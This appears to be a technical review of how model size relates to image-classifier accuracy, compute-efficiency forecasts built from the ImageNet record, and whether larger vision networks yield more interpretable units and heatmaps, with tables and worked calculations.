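In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) studied networks small enough for microcontrollers and cheap sensors. They trained 18 networks, with 22,000 to 19.8 million parameters, five times each on CIFAR-100. Some were plain four-stage convolutional networks and the others were versions of MobileNetV2, a successor of MobileNet. Within each family, only the width varied. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

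| Family | Parameters | Top-1 accuracy | Points gained per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22,000 | 41.7% | – |
| Plain | 307,000 | 66.5% | 6.5 |
| Plain | 1.2 million | 71.8% | 2.7 |
| Plain | 4.7 million | 75.3% | 1.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 214,000 | 51.9% | – |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.4 million | 67.0% | 4.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 5.1 million | 69.3% | 2.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 million | 70.0% | 0.8 |
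| MobileNetV2 | 19.8 million | 70.2% | 0.1 |

The last increase in MobileNetV2's size more than doubled its parameters and added 0.14 points of accuracy. Accuracy varied between runs by about 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the gain may be zero. At this size, the network has nearly 400 parameters for each of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images. But the dataset can't be the only limit, because a plain network with a quarter of the parameters scored five points more. MobileNetV2 is designed to reduce computation, and Alnemari and colleagues suspect that this design turns parameters into accuracy less efficiently. They didn't train the plain network beyond 4.7 million parameters, so its accuracy may level off too.

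They also asked whether small networks make the same mistakes as large ones, only more of them. For the smallest and largest plain networks, they divided the number of test pictures that both missed by the number that at least one missed. The result was 0.35, compared with 0.70 for two runs of the smallest network with different random seeds. They interpreted the 0.35 as a major change in which pictures are misclassified.

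That reading is too strong. The smallest network missed about 5,830 of the 10,000 test pictures and the largest about 2,470, so the ratio would be only 0.42 even if the small network had also missed every picture the large one missed. A ratio of 0.35 means the two networks missed about 2,150 of the same pictures. The large network therefore missed about 320 pictures that the small one got right, roughly 13% of its errors. Increasing the network's size mostly removed mistakes and added few new ones.

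Still, 320 pictures matter to someone who tests a large network and then ships a small one, and Alnemari and colleagues' advice to test at the size one will use is sound.

### Classes, rare cases and unfamiliar pictures

The clearer change was a narrower gap between the best and worst classes. The smallest plain network averaged 10.2% accuracy on its five worst classes and 78.3% on its five best, while the largest averaged 52.6% and 94.0%. Small networks rarely identified some classes correctly, typically those in pairs that look alike, such as boy and girl, maple and oak, or leopard and tiger.

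The larger network gained 42 percentage points of accuracy on the worst classes and 16 on the best, but it removed a larger share of the errors on the best classes, 72% compared with 47% on the worst. The gain in percentage points matters more to a user who needs every class to be at least passable.

Larger networks can still confuse similar classes. In the Alzheimer's comparison, between 51% and 79% of each network's errors were mix-ups between no dementia and very mild dementia, the distinction that would matter most for early diagnosis. VGG-16 made 22 of these errors and MobileNetV3-L made 36. The gap was much wider on all other errors, where VGG-16 made 6 and MobileNetV3-L made 35. A single slice may not contain enough information to tell very mild dementia from no dementia.

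Alnemari and colleagues warn that a small network would sacrifice rare classes first, but they didn't test this. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in every class, so their hard classes are hard because of what they look like, not because examples are scarce. Shi and colleagues provide better evidence on rare cases, as their larger vision transformers kept their lead on rare and difficult pictures.

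Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a network's confidence is justified. In a well-calibrated network, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The plain network with 1.2 million parameters had an average confidence of 83% but an accuracy of 72%. The smallest one had an average confidence almost equal to its 42% accuracy, though Alnemari and colleagues point out that this was because it was unsure of nearly everything. In MobileNetV2's last step, from 9.0 to 19.8 million parameters, accuracy stayed the same, but the network became more overconfident and its calibration error rose from 0.059 to 0.072.

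Larger networks have done well on unfamiliar images of the classes they were trained on. Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rises by slightly more than one point for each point gained on ImageNet, and ViT-22B improved on ViT-G far more on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet than on ImageNet itself. Fang and colleagues draw a distinction that helps reconcile these gains with their own results. Such tests keep the same classes and use the network without further training, whereas the practical tasks Fang and colleagues studied have new classes and supply new training images. Fine-tuning on those images may erase much of a better network's initial advantage.

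### When size helps

The table covers size and, where researchers measured only that, ImageNet accuracy.

| Condition | Effect of a larger or more accurate network | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Web photographs, pre-trained network | Nearly always helps | Kornblith and colleagues |
| ImageNet's classes in new or unusual pictures | Helps at least as much, in points, as on ImageNet | Recht and colleagues; ViT-22B's results |
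| Many classes, hundreds of images in each | Helps, and more as classes are added | Konuk and Smith |
| Similar-looking classes that a small network has given up on | Large gains in points, until the design saturates | Alnemari and colleagues |
| Few classes, fixed amount of arithmetic | Extra depth tends to hurt, extra width helps a little | Tuggener and colleagues |
| Medical, farm and satellite pictures, under 50,000 for training | Little or no gain on four tasks of six; on retina pictures, better data and augmentation helped more | Fang and colleagues |
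| Frozen network, pictures unlike its pre-training data | Gains stop early, and fine-tuning can restore them | Abnar and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues |
| Network that can only just fit its training images, some with wrong labels | Can hurt, though a much larger network may recover | Nakkiran and colleagues |
| A few thousand brain-scan slices, pre-trained network | No gain from depth; a loss is unproven | Zuniga and colleagues |
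| Task on which most networks already score about 99% | None worth paying for | Fang and colleagues; Tuggener and colleagues |

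## 2020 to 2026: forecasts drawn from the ImageNet record

ImageNet has one of the longest runs of comparable scores in AI research, so forecasters have used it to estimate how fast AI improves in general. They asked how much of the gain since 2012 came from using more compute and how much from using it more efficiently.

### The compute needed to match AlexNet

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI measured how the computation needed to reach AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1% had fallen. They trained later networks from scratch, mostly with PyTorch's standard code and settings, and recorded how many passes through ImageNet each one took to reach that accuracy.

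AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion multiply-adds per image, and EfficientNet-B0 took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. Both used the same number of images per pass, so the ratio of their training compute is (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or about 44. The compute needed therefore halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same period.

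| Network | Passes to reach the bar | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | Compute relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 12 | 7.98 | 1.4 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 7 | 11.46 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 3.86 | 0.45 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 0.23 |
| MobileNet | 11 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

The target, AlexNet's accuracy, is low, which favours small networks. VGG-11 and the wide ResNet-50 reached it in far fewer passes through the training data than AlexNet, but they needed more compute in total because each pass required so much more. Hernandez and Brown also shrank a ResNet-50 to a size better suited to the target, and this alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.1.

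The factor of 44 depends on some choices. AlexNet was within 0.3 points of the bar after 62 passes, and using that count would give a factor of 30. Many later networks at first reached the bar exactly at the 31st pass, when the training schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) by a factor of ten. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, which often made a network look two to four times more efficient. They also left out the computation used by the automated search behind EfficientNet.

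Hernandez and Brown think the 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy understates overall progress. No earlier system could reach that accuracy at all, and their method doesn't count that advance. As a check, they repeated the measurement with ResNet-50's accuracy as the bar and found a tenfold fall in four years, or a halving every 17 months.

### Error against compute across papers

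Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, let accuracy vary and collected published results instead of training anything. Thompson and colleagues revised the paper in 2022, by which time they had 208 ImageNet models. Only 80 of those came with enough detail to work out the operations used in training. For these 80 they fitted

log₁₀(error) = −0.629 − 0.082 × log₁₀(compute)

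where error is top-1 error and compute is a multiple of AlexNet's. A straight line in logarithms is a power law, so this is the formula from the first section with b equal to 0.082. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.082), or 0.83, and so removes about 17% of the remaining mistakes.

If performance means one divided by the error, compute grows as performance to the power 1/b, where b is the slope of the fitted line. Rounding b to 0.08 gives a power of 12.5, so halving the error takes 2^12.5, or over 5,000, times the compute. The 95% interval for the power is 10.6 to 14.1, which corresponds to about 1,500 to 17,500 times the compute. The line accounts for 71% of the variation in the logarithm of the error.

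Thompson and colleagues compare the estimated 5,000-fold increase in compute with a rough theoretical minimum. Statistical error falls at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so reducing it k-fold takes at least k² times the data. If the network has more parameters than examples, it has to grow along with the data, and compute then grows as k⁴. Halving the error would therefore take at least 16 times the compute. They see the gap between 16 and 5,000 as a sign that much better algorithms may exist.

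Their second regression adds the year of publication:

log₁₀(error) = constant − 0.065 × log₁₀(compute) − 0.022 × year

In this fit, the error at fixed compute falls by about 5% of its value each year. Three years of better methods lower the logarithm of the error by 0.066, about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. The fit explains 82% of the variation, up from 71%.

The slope for compute also becomes shallower, from 0.082 to 0.065. Later networks usually had both more compute and better methods, so leaving the year out of the regression counts gains from better methods as gains from compute. With the year held fixed, the power rises to 15.5, and halving the error through compute alone takes about 46,000 times as much compute. Adding the year therefore makes progress look faster and extra compute less useful.

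### The forecast of 5% error by 2025

In 2021 the same team made its argument in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* extends the trend in the best ImageNet results and projects a 5% top-1 error by 2025. Training such a system would take 10^28 operations, cost $100 billion, and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. Thompson and colleagues expected that researchers would find cheaper methods or progress would stall, and that nobody would pay this much.

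The trend line in the 2020 paper projected that the record error would fall 6.5 points from 11.5%, but it has fallen only about 2.6. CoCa reached 9.0% in 2022, and the best result since then is about 8.9%. The prediction that progress would slow was more accurate, but it's hard to say whether cost was the reason, because wrong labels and the leading laboratories' loss of interest in fine-tuning for ImageNet would also slow it.

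The cost estimate is the weakest part of the forecast. The 2022 revision puts 5% error at about 10^26 operations and $1 billion, a hundredth of the earlier figures, even though the headline power had risen from 9 to 12.5. The projections probably don't use the headline power, since both match a separate fit in which Thompson and colleagues estimated compute from the number of processors, their speed and the training time. That fit gave a power of about 14 in 2020 and 10.8 in 2022. With the 2020 power, going from 11.5% to 5% error takes 2.3^14, or about 100,000, times the compute, which agrees with the published increase from 10^23 to 10^28 operations.

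The magazine article describes a ninth-power relationship and then gives the $100 billion estimate, but a ninth power from the same starting point would require about 1,800 times the compute and cost roughly $2 billion. An exponential curve fits the data about as well as the power law, but in the 2022 revision it gives 10^30 operations instead of 10^26. Reasonable fits to the same data therefore give projections too far apart to support a budget, though all of them imply that a 5% error rate was far away.

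### Effective compute and effective data

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, built on Thompson and colleagues' collection. Their dataset leaves out networks that came from automated searches, and retrained versions of older networks. They wanted to separate compute, data and better methods, so they fitted a formula with a place for each:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

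C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

C is the effective compute and D the effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. Compute and images are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two results, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. The year terms represent better algorithms, which achieve higher accuracy with the same compute or images.

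For AlexNet both logarithms are zero, and the formula gives 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%. With unlimited compute the first factor would rise to 1, so a network with 2012 methods and AlexNet's images could never pass 85.6%.

The halving time comes from the two coefficients in C. A year of better methods adds 0.159, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Better methods have the same effect as doubling the compute every 0.107 / 0.159 years, about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu report 8.95 months, the average over many refits on resampled data, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. The same calculation for images is much less certain, because the year term in D is small and its interval includes zero. Most of the measured gain from algorithms comes from needing less compute.

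To divide the credit for an improvement, they use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players who produced it. The formula isn't a simple sum, so each factor's credit depends on the order in which the factors change. The method averages that credit over every possible order.

ResNet-50 makes a good example because it used the same images as AlexNet, which leaves two factors. It came three years later and took about six times the compute. Putting those numbers into the formula gives:

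| Order | Change made first | Change made second |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, then compute | 60.7% → 68.8% (algorithms, 8.1 points) | 68.8% → 72.3% (compute, 3.5 points) |
| Compute, then algorithms | 60.7% → 65.3% (compute, 4.6 points) | 65.3% → 72.3% (algorithms, 7.0 points) |

On average, algorithms contribute 7.6 points and compute 4.1, or 65% and 35%, the same split that Erdil and Besiroglu publish. The formula's 72.3% is about four points below ResNet-50's real accuracy, so the percentages divide up a predicted gain and not the measured one. With data as a third factor there are six orders to average. Some of their other results are:

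| Step | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet → ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet → ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 → ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 → BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, attributes roughly 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. These are averages over a period in which the main source of progress changed. Better methods produced most of the gains while every team trained on the same 1.28 million images, but compute and data produced most of them once Google and others moved to hundreds of millions.

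### Objections to fits across papers

Each point in these regressions is a different network with its own design, training recipe and data. Changing the recipe alone has moved ResNet-50's accuracy by almost five points. A year term accounts for the average improvement in methods, but not for differences within a year. The fit overestimates the effect of compute if the teams with the most compute also had the best methods, and underestimates it if small teams did. Experiments in which one team trains every network, such as those behind Zhai and colleagues' scaling law, avoid most of this bias.

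Thompson and colleagues answered this in the 2022 revision. They say an experiment on one family of networks misses whatever the rest of the field invents. It can also mislead, because researchers often start from a good large network and shrink it. If a classifier became useless when training used one operation fewer, its error plotted against compute would fall almost vertically. It would seem to scale very well, although researchers would have learned nothing about making it bigger.

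Their real example is NASNet, a family of networks found by automated search, in which the compute needed grows with 1/error raised to an exponent of only 5.3. Extending that trend to the compute of a much larger vision model predicts 6.85% error, more than two percentage points lower than any classifier has achieved. EfficientNets stay close to the best results at every size, and their exponent is 12.3, almost the same as the 12.2 the team finds for the field.

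NASNet is a good reason not to extrapolate from one family. It is a weaker objection to the work of Zhai and colleagues, who took the best network at each compute budget from a wide range of sizes and still found an orderly curve. The agreement with EfficientNet is weaker support than it looks, because EfficientNet's poor returns may come partly from its fixed dataset.

Any estimate of efficiency depends on the accuracy threshold chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu used their formula to calculate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given top-1 accuracy halves.

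| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The measured rate of progress differs by more than a factor of ten between the lowest and highest accuracy thresholds. Near its maximum accuracy, an old method needs almost unlimited compute to gain another point, so any newer method looks enormously more efficient. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that Hernandez and Brown's low threshold therefore understates progress.

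That can't be the main reason the two estimates differ. At 60%, close to AlexNet's accuracy, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives 7.7 months, less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16. Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that retrained networks benefit from faster software libraries, but this could affect only the models whose compute they estimated from processor time, because a faster library doesn't reduce the number of operations. The simplest explanation is that the data are noisy. Sixteen months is well inside their interval, and they report that the fitting procedure sometimes jumped to a quite different solution that fit nearly as well.

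ImageNet's wrong labels cause a different problem, because neither formula includes an error floor. Thompson and colleagues' line continues to zero error, and Erdil and Besiroglu's accuracy rises towards 100%. With b at 0.3, going from 18% error to 9% takes ten times the compute without a floor and about 50 times with a floor of five points. Someone who fits a plain power law to the second case will greatly underestimate how effective compute is.

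This can account for only part of the measured power of 12.5, but it makes the extrapolation to 5% error very doubtful. If the floor is near five points, no amount of compute, including the projected $100 billion worth, would reach 5% error through better object recognition.

### From ImageNet to forecasts of AI in general

Hernandez and Brown were the first to apply the ImageNet rate to AI training more broadly. OpenAI had calculated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied that growth by the 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured up to 2018, and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective" compute. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, since most of the largest runs did not train image classifiers.

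Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* applies the same multiplication to the future. It estimates when AI will arrive that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. For each year it works through these steps:

1. It projects how much money a developer will spend on one training run and how many operations a dollar will buy, which gives the physical compute.
2. It multiplies this by the expected gain from better algorithms, which gives the effective compute.
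3. It compares the result with an estimate of the compute that such an AI would need, based on scaling laws for language models and on staff judgement.

The second step uses Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month figure, which is equivalent to 0.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.5, a year. Epoch AI gives this rate an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775 orders of magnitude. Because language models may not improve at the same rate as image classifiers, it then applies a "domain transfer multiplier", which it set by polling its own staff. With the default settings, the model gives a 57% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI says these figures come from extrapolating trends and are not its overall view.

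Small differences in the rate compound. Over seven years, a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year makes compute go about 630 times further. The low end of the interval gives about 50 times and the high end about 270,000. The date a forecast gives for transformative AI therefore depends heavily on an image-classification statistic with an uncertainty range of 4 to 25 months.

It isn't clear how much the vision estimate affected the published probabilities. Epoch AI replaced an earlier staff poll with it in July 2023 and revised the range that October. The technical specification on the same page still has a distribution that matches the old poll, with an average of 0.55 and an 80% interval from 0.35 to 0.75. The specification also sets the transfer multiplier's median at about two thirds, which means Epoch AI's staff expected slower progress in the relevant models than in vision.

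### Estimates for language models

Later estimates suggest the opposite. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies a similar approach to more than 200 published results on text prediction and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this estimate with a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate based on prices, and gets halving times of six to eight months for all three.

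Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid relying on any single test. They placed 179 language models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

with a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. A benchmark that every new model aces tells nothing about which is better, but a harder one that shares some models with it can extend the scale. Their estimate of efficiency gains is about sixfold a year, which they describe as higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. In orders of magnitude it is 0.78 a year, the very top of Epoch AI's range for vision.

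| Estimate | Subject | Halving time of the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet, AlexNet's accuracy | 16 months |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2022 | ImageNet, regression with the year | about 11 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet, formula with compute and data | 9 months (4 to 25) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction | 8 months (5 to 14) |
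| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 38 benchmarks | about 5 months |

The table leaves out a much higher figure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the compute needed to match an earlier language model, just as Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to match AlexNet. Its author expects that compute to fall 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

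All of these estimates treat efficiency as one number that grows over time. The best evidence against this is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They started from an estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, then trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period. The inventions they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain in models that small.

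Most of the remaining efficiency gains seem to depend on scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the older type of network it replaced to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2017's training budgets, the gap is about 77 times. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model, and can look exponential against one baseline and zero against another.

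Vision transformers were less accurate than ResNets when trained on 1.3 million images and more accurate when trained on 300 million, so the gain from switching depends on how much data and compute a team has. Erdil and Besiroglu mention an experiment in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy updated a 1989 digit-reading network with modern methods. He more than halved its error without extra data or compute, but a miniature vision transformer with the same compute did poorly. A rate of progress measured at AlexNet's scale may therefore describe small teams' gains fairly well but be a poor guide to the largest training runs.

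## 2017 to 2026: whether larger classifiers are harder to interpret

Forecasters rate a classifier by its accuracy and compute, but a doctor who uses one to help read an X-ray also needs to know why it gave its answer. Larger networks could be harder to interpret because they have more parts to follow, or easier if the extra units let them represent features separately.

Researchers have tested in two ways whether larger classifiers are harder to interpret. Some check whether people can tell what makes a single unit in the network respond. Others draw a heatmap over the image after the network has classified it, and check whether the heatmap marks the right place. The two tests can give different results, because a network could have perfectly clear units and still base its decision on the wrong part of the image.

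### What single units respond to

In a convolutional network, a unit usually means one channel. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matched units with a list of concepts covering objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. The method runs pictures with labelled regions through the network, marks where a unit responds most strongly, and measures how much those areas overlap the regions labelled with a concept such as "lamp" or "grass". If the overlap is large enough, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

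They also tested whether single units are the right thing to examine. If a layer stored its features in arbitrary mixtures of units, a random mixture would match the concepts as often as a single unit does. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, concludes that single units are significantly more interpretable than random mixtures.

Bau and colleagues found the largest number of distinct detectors in ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, which suggested that deeper networks were easier to interpret. The order does not follow parameter count, since VGG-16 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-152. Counting detectors also favours networks with many channels. ResNet-152 ends with 2,048 channels and AlexNet with 256, so ResNet had eight times as many channels that could match a concept.

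Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested people's understanding directly. They had two reasons to expect scale to improve it. A larger network has room to give each feature its own unit, while a smaller one may have to pack several into the same unit. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, so they may rely on features that people recognise.

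They chose nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were deeper or wider than others, and two were vision transformers. Two had learned from 400 million captioned pictures, and one had been hardened against adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier. From each network the team drew about 84 units at random and tested them as follows:

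1. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate the unit and nine that hardly activate it.
2. Two new photographs appear between them. One activates the unit strongly and the other does not.
3. The participant picks the one that should activate it more. Guessing gives 50%.

The example images were either real ImageNet photographs or synthetic pictures called feature visualizations, which a program makes by adjusting pixels step by step to raise the unit's response. More than 1,900 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. About 76,000 responses passed all quality checks, and 30 people judged each unit.

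With real photographs as examples, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, although the networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. No newer network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored slightly lower. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Synthetic pictures helped participants less than photographs did for every network, and scores with synthetic pictures tended to fall as ImageNet accuracy rose. Participants did better with synthetic pictures for the hardened ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one, but photographs still helped much more.

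The 80% score overstates how well people understood the units, because they chose between the most and least activating photographs in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its caption-trained version with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Even that small change made scores drop sharply, and with synthetic examples participants did little better than guessing. Units that were easy in the first test were not reliably easy in the second. Participants could recognise what activates a unit most, but could not predict much of its usual behaviour.

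The experiment is good evidence that a thirteenfold increase in parameters does not make single units clearer. It is weaker evidence about networks with billions of parameters, which Zimmermann and colleagues did not test, though they think larger networks would be unlikely to change the result. Clarity also varied far more between units within one network than between the networks' averages.

More training data did change which layers had the clearest units. In both caption-trained networks, later layers were easier to interpret than early ones, but this pattern was much weaker in networks of the same design trained on ImageNet. Large-scale pre-training may therefore make the last layers easier to understand and the first layers harder.

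All of this assumes that a network stores each feature in one unit. Participants beat chance, so the assumption is at least partly right, but a network could also spread a feature over many units. One way to look for such features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second, wider network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features at a time. Each of these features can combine many units. If large classifiers pack more features into each unit, their units would be harder to interpret even if the features themselves stayed clear. The nine-network experiment tested only units, so it cannot rule this out. A fair comparison of features across classifiers would have to use the same autoencoder size and training, because both affect which features the autoencoder finds.

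### How a heatmap explains a decision

Heatmaps are the most common type of post-hoc explanation, which explains a decision after the network has made it. The simplest kind is a saliency map, which shows how strongly the class score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, measured by the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel k and averages it over the grid to get a weight w_k for the channel. It then adds up the channels' activity A_k, position by position:

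heat = ReLU(Σ_k w_k × A_k)

The ReLU keeps only positions that contribute positively to the class score. Grad-CAM then stretches the result to the size of the image. For a ResNet and a 224-pixel image, the heatmap is coarse because the grid is 7x7 and each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide.

Integrated gradients compares the picture with a baseline, usually a black image. It fades from the baseline to the real picture in small steps, computes each pixel's gradient at every step, and takes the average:

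attribution of a pixel = (its value − its baseline value) × its average gradient along the way

The pixels' attributions add up to the difference between the network's scores for the picture and the baseline. Averaging also gives credit to pixels that plain gradients miss. Suppose the score rises by 1 as a pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5 and then stays flat up to 1. At full brightness the gradient is 0, so a saliency map gives the pixel no credit. Along the path, the gradient is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 1, so the pixel gets credit for the whole rise.

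### Scoring a heatmap against a mask

To grade heatmaps automatically, researchers need images on which someone has marked the relevant region, known as a mask. Relevance Rank Accuracy, or RRA, compares the hottest pixels with the mask:

RRA = (number of the K hottest pixels that lie inside the mask) / K

where K is the number of pixels in the mask. Take a picture of 100 pixels in which a tumour covers 10. If 4 of the heatmap's 10 hottest pixels lie on the tumour, RRA is 0.4. A heatmap that ranked pixels at random would put about 10% of its hottest pixels there and score 0.1. The score to beat is therefore the share of the image that the mask covers, and it differs between datasets.

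*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) uses RRA and introduces a second measure, Dual-Polarity Precision, which averages the share of positive attribution inside the mask and the share of negative attribution outside it. If a mask covers a share m of the image, a random heatmap with positive and negative values gets m on the first and 1 − m on the second, so its score is always 0.5. Grad-CAM has no negative values, so it can score at most 0.5.

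### Eleven networks on three datasets

Cedro and Chlebus trained four ResNets and three DenseNets from scratch and fine-tuned four pre-trained networks, two of them vision transformers. The networks range from 6.9 million to 303 million parameters. Each learned a yes-or-no task on one of three datasets: 4,369 chest X-rays, some from patients with COVID-19; 7,390 photographs of cats and dogs; and 12,047 chest X-rays, some showing a pneumothorax (air trapped around a collapsed lung). The researchers repeated every run with three random seeds and scored heatmaps on 200 test images per seed.

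They drew the heatmaps with five methods: saliency maps, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and feature permutation. GradientSHAP averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture and random baselines. Feature permutation swaps 16-pixel patches between images and measures how much the results worsen. The table gives RRA for Grad-CAM. Its last row shows the average share of the image that the masks cover, which is roughly what a random heatmap would score.

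| Network | Parameters (millions) | Pets | COVID-19 X-rays | Pneumothorax X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 0.368 | 0.258 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 | 0.360 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 0.373 | 0.229 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 0.411 | 0.253 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.9 | 0.383 | 0.221 | 0.024 |
| DenseNet-169 | 12.5 | 0.406 | 0.285 | 0.024 |
| DenseNet-201 | 18.1 | 0.368 | 0.323 | 0.017 |
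| ViT-B/16, pre-trained | 85.5 | 0.313 | 0.195 | 0.009 |
| ViT-L/16, pre-trained | 302.8 | 0.315 | 0.203 | 0.016 |
| Random heatmap | – | 0.297 | 0.181 | 0.014 |

ResNet-101 has the best heatmaps of the four ResNets on pets but not on either set of X-rays. DenseNet-201 leads its family on the COVID-19 X-rays and comes last on pets. The vision transformers' heatmaps score little better than random ones, but the models' size is probably not the reason. Grad-CAM was designed for the grids of convolutional networks, and Cedro and Chlebus had to adapt it for transformers. With plain saliency maps on the COVID-19 X-rays, ViT-B/16 scored 0.293 and ResNet-18 scored 0.283.

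To test the effect of size, the study compared networks within each of the three families, on each dataset, with each method and both measures, for a total of 90 tests. It found no significant difference in 48 of them. The largest network in the family scored best in 11, and a smaller network did at least as well in the other 31. Most of the differences were negligible or small.

The 11 out of 42 result is not evidence that size makes heatmaps worse. If size made no difference, the largest of four ResNets would come first a quarter of the time, the largest of three DenseNets a third, and the larger of two transformers half. Eleven out of 42 is 26%, at the low end of that range.

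Many of the tests also compared heatmaps that were no better than random. With saliency maps, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, which account for 27 of the 90 tests, every network on every dataset had a Dual-Polarity Precision between 0.495 and 0.504, about what a random heatmap would get. On the COVID-19 X-rays, ViT-L/16 beat ViT-B/16 on this measure with all three methods, and the differences were statistically significant but only 0.002 to 0.004. The study therefore gives reason not to assume that a larger network has better-placed heatmaps, but it does not show that smaller networks are more interpretable.

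Pre-training sometimes mattered more than size. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet scored 0.458 with Grad-CAM on pets, more than any network in the table. On the COVID-19 X-rays, though, the version trained from scratch had the better saliency maps. Across 60 tests of pre-training, pre-training was better in 15, training from scratch was better in 15, and the other 30 showed no significant difference.

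Another check was whether heatmaps depend on what the network has learned. Cedro and Chlebus gave ten randomly chosen layers new random weights and measured how much the heatmap changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for no remaining correlation. With saliency maps, the change was 0.79 for ResNet-18 and 0.89 for ResNet-101, although ten layers are a much smaller part of the deeper network. Integrated gradients gave a similar gap, but Grad-CAM reversed the order. With most methods, heatmaps changed more for the smaller ViT-B/16 than for ViT-L/16. Pre-training again had a larger effect than depth, raising the saliency figure for ResNet-50 from 0.85 to nearly 1.

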